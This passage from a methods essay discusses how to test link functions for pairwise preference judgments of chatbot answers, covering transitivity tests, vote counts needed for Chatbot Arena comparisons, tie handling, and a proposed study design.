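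The two-step test alone can also point to the wrong link, because a normal link with random choices on 6.5% of comparisons predicts 90% for A against C, the same as a logistic link with no lapses. A researcher who pools annotators could also mistake differences in their reliability for frequent lapses. The two annotators from earlier, with reliabilities of 2 and 0.5, average 75% at one step and 86% at two.

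### Testing for any link at all

Some tests don't need a candidate link. The quadruple condition implies that if people split evenly between A and B, both must beat a third answer C equally often. A threshold breaks this rule. Suppose the threshold is 1, A is 0.9 better than B, and B is 2 better than C. Annotators then guess between A and B, but they choose A over C 87% of the time and B over C only 73%. About 125 judgments each of A against C and B against C would be enough to detect the difference. This tests for a threshold more directly than collecting more comparisons of A with B.

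Strong transitivity, which the results of the rectangle experiment violated, follows from the quadruple condition but is weaker. Ryan shows the difference with a link that rises linearly and then levels off at 75%. Two good answers of unequal quality then both beat a bad one 75% of the time, even though people choose the better of the two more often than not. These choice rates satisfy strong transitivity but violate the quadruple condition. Davidson and Marschak point out that with only three answers, a scale requires only strong transitivity. Three answers can therefore be enough to rule out a particular link, such as the logistic, but ruling out every rising link often takes four or more.

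Davidson and Marschak tested strong transitivity by counting how often the choices of 17 Stanford students formed cycles. Each student made 319 choices between small bets. Cycles would appear in 25% of triples if all combinations of choice rates were equally likely, and in 13.75% if only the combinations allowed by strong transitivity were equally likely. Most students were far below 13.75%. This only mildly supports a single scale, because people with firm preferences also rarely produce cycles under weaker rules, including the moderate transitivity that held for the rectangles.

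In a later experiment with the opposite result, reported in *Empirical tests of stochastic binary choice models*, Pan gave people repeated choices between pairs of prospects and rejected the hypothesis that the chance of choosing one rises with how strongly people prefer it. The data were more consistent with a choice rate that depends on both values but not through their difference. Ryan notes a related weakness of gap-based models, which is that people almost never choose a bet that is obviously worse in every respect, however small the difference. The bicycle with a bell is a similar case.

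AI judges fail this sort of test as well. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examined the choices of several language models and found significant violations of strong transitivity for every model on every dataset. No single ranking with independent, identically distributed noise could explain these violations, so neither the logistic nor the normal link can be right for those judges. Nobody seems to have published the equivalent test for people comparing chatbot answers.

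A formal test is available for such a study. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, start with a stated link, find the values that best fit the choices, and measure how far the actual choice rates lie from the closest ones the link can produce. When the data cover every pair, the smallest misfit that a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to

1 / √(number of answers × judgments per pair)

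With a fixed number of judgments, it is therefore better to compare fewer answers and collect more judgments per pair. Ten answers with 100 judgments per pair take 4,500 judgments. Twenty answers with 24 per pair take about the same number, but the smallest detectable misfit is about 1.4 times as large. The test treats A against B and B against A as the same comparison, so a strong position bias would count as a failure of the link. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) examines which sets of choice rates the Bradley-Terry model can represent.

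### How many judgments do people usually collect?

Typical evaluations are too small for this. Lee studied a simpler question, how many votes it takes to show that people prefer one model to another at all. If the true win rate differs from 50% by δ, then a 90% chance of detecting the difference requires about

n = 2.63 / δ²

A win rate of 56% makes δ 0.06, so it takes 731 votes. Halving the margin to 53% would take four times as many.

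Lee applied the formula to the 34 pairs of Chatbot Arena models with at least 200 votes for one side or the other. The median margin was 32 points, which takes only 26 votes to detect. But six of the pairs (17.6%) were within 10 points of even, and half of those would need more than about 500 votes. With so few pairs, the true share within 10 points could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 34%.

For BigCodeArena, where people compare programs after running them, Lee reports that 41% of pairs of models had win rates between 40% and 60%. This analysis included pairs with as few as ten votes. With ten votes, a model that truly wins 70% of the time would fall in that range about a third of the time, so the 41% may be too high.

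An even split between two models also doesn't mean that their answers are close in quality. One model might write much better code and the other much better poems. Lee's near-ties therefore don't show how often annotators are nearly indifferent between two answers.

Lee leaves out ties and describes the result as a best case, on the grounds that including them can only reduce the information per judgment. This is true if votes are counted after the ties are removed, but not if every collected vote is counted. The median tie rate among the closely matched Arena pairs was 21%, so getting 731 votes for one side or the other would mean collecting about 926. Keeping the ties can't reduce the total information, because an analyst can always ignore them.

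As a check, Lee also counted each tie as half a vote for each side, and concluded that this raises the number of votes required. In the 56% example, it shrinks the margin from 6 points to 4.7, and the formula then gives about 1,170 votes. But the formula assumes that every vote is 0 or 1. Half votes lower the variance, and correcting for that brings the number back to 926.

Without a tie button, the best case of 731 votes holds only if ties follow Davidson's model. Under the Rao-Kupper model, forced choices would require about 1,070 votes if ties reflect a criterion, or about 1,170 if annotators guess on pairs they would have called a tie.

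Dropping ties can also distort a test of the link. Suppose forced choices are perfectly logistic and ties follow the Rao-Kupper model with ν = 2. If A beats B and B beats C in 75% of the untied votes, A beats C in 89.4% of them, instead of the 90% that a logistic link predicts. This shortfall looks like a small lapse rate. A study of the link should therefore force a choice first, then ask annotators whether there was any real difference.

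### A study that would settle the question

Existing datasets can't separate the link from lapses, position bias and differences between people. A purpose-built study could, with four kinds of comparison.

| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Answers degraded in graded steps | The shape of the link, and any flat stretch near zero |
| The same pair, judged again by the same person in reverse order | Position bias, and each person's own noise as opposed to disagreement |
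| Two versions with identical content | Position bias at a gap of zero, and the criterion for "no difference" |
| One obviously better answer | The lapse rate |

For each of about 20 prompts, a writer starts with a good answer and produces a series of worse ones by adding mistakes or removing useful facts. The number of mistakes gives the order of the answers but not the gaps between them, since a fifth mistake may matter less than the first. A pilot study would then select versions so that annotators prefer each one to the next worse one about 75% of the time, and these versions would form the scale. The main study must measure those rates again with new votes, because with 50 pilot votes, a true rate of 70% or 80% can easily appear as 75%. Some series should use smaller steps, because a scale with only 75% steps can't show how annotators choose between answers that are closer in quality.

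The versions need fresh wording at every step. If they were light edits of one another, choosing between neighbors would be as easy as choosing the bicycle with the bell. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide a precedent in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. To study how people judge similarity, they took 90 pairs of chatbot answers and edited some so that the form varied while the meaning stayed the same. People's ratings of overall similarity depended mostly on meaning, but form also mattered. A standard automatic measure of similarity did not correlate significantly with people's ratings of form. The researcher should therefore have people rate how similar the answers are, and use pairs with about the same similarity across one, two and three steps.

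Prompts may still differ in noise, and Fang and colleagues showed that comparisons alone can't separate noise from the size of the gaps. Finding the shape of the link doesn't require separating them, because each prompt's ruler uses its own step as the unit.

Suppose one annotator judges the same pair many times in both orders, and picks A 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. On the logistic scale these are 2 and 0. Half their sum gives a gap of 1 between A and B, and half their difference gives a position bias of 1.

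Repeated judgments from the same person also matter because people differ. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that when annotators have different preferences, pairwise choices alone are not enough to determine how those preferences are distributed. If each judgment is labeled by annotator, the researcher can fit each annotator's curve separately, or at least group annotators with similar reliability.

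The main danger in repeating a comparison is that annotators may remember their first choice. In a pilot study, Davidson and Marschak offered students the same bets more than once and found that they almost always repeated their choice, even when the order was reversed and other bets came in between. The students' remarks suggested that they remembered what they had picked. After that, Davidson and Marschak never showed a student the same pair twice. Answers to prompts are more memorable than bets, so a researcher could wait several days and reword both answers before asking for the second judgment. Repeating some pairs word for word would show how much memory adds to consistency.

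**Pairs with identical content** are the equivalent of the placebo pairs in the taste tests, reworded so that annotators don't notice the match. Apart from position bias, choices should split evenly. Asking annotators afterward whether there was a real difference gives an estimate of each person's criterion for reporting one. If one wording is slightly better, comparing both with a third answer will reveal it.

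Obvious pairs, such as right and wrong answers to simple sums or other checkable questions, could show how often annotators choose at random. If they did so on 10% of 1,000 such pairs, the estimate of that share would usually be within about 3 percentage points. This would be enough to distinguish the normal link with 6.5% lapses from the logistic link with none, since the first implies errors on about 3% of obvious pairs and the second on almost none.

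The number of judgments needed depends on the question. Finding a threshold or a high lapse rate would take hundreds or a few thousand. Separating the logistic link from the normal with two steps would take about 30,000, or 300 choices from each of 100 people. Davidson and Marschak's students each made about that many choices in three sessions of under an hour, but reading two chatbot answers takes longer than reading two bets. At two minutes per comparison, the annotators would need 1,000 hours in total.

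The researcher should therefore start with the quadruple condition, using chains of four or more answers and a few hundred judgments per pair. If annotators clearly violate it even after the analysis accounts for position and differences between people, no link based on the gap alone can describe them, and the researcher would have no reason to pay for the other 1,000 hours.
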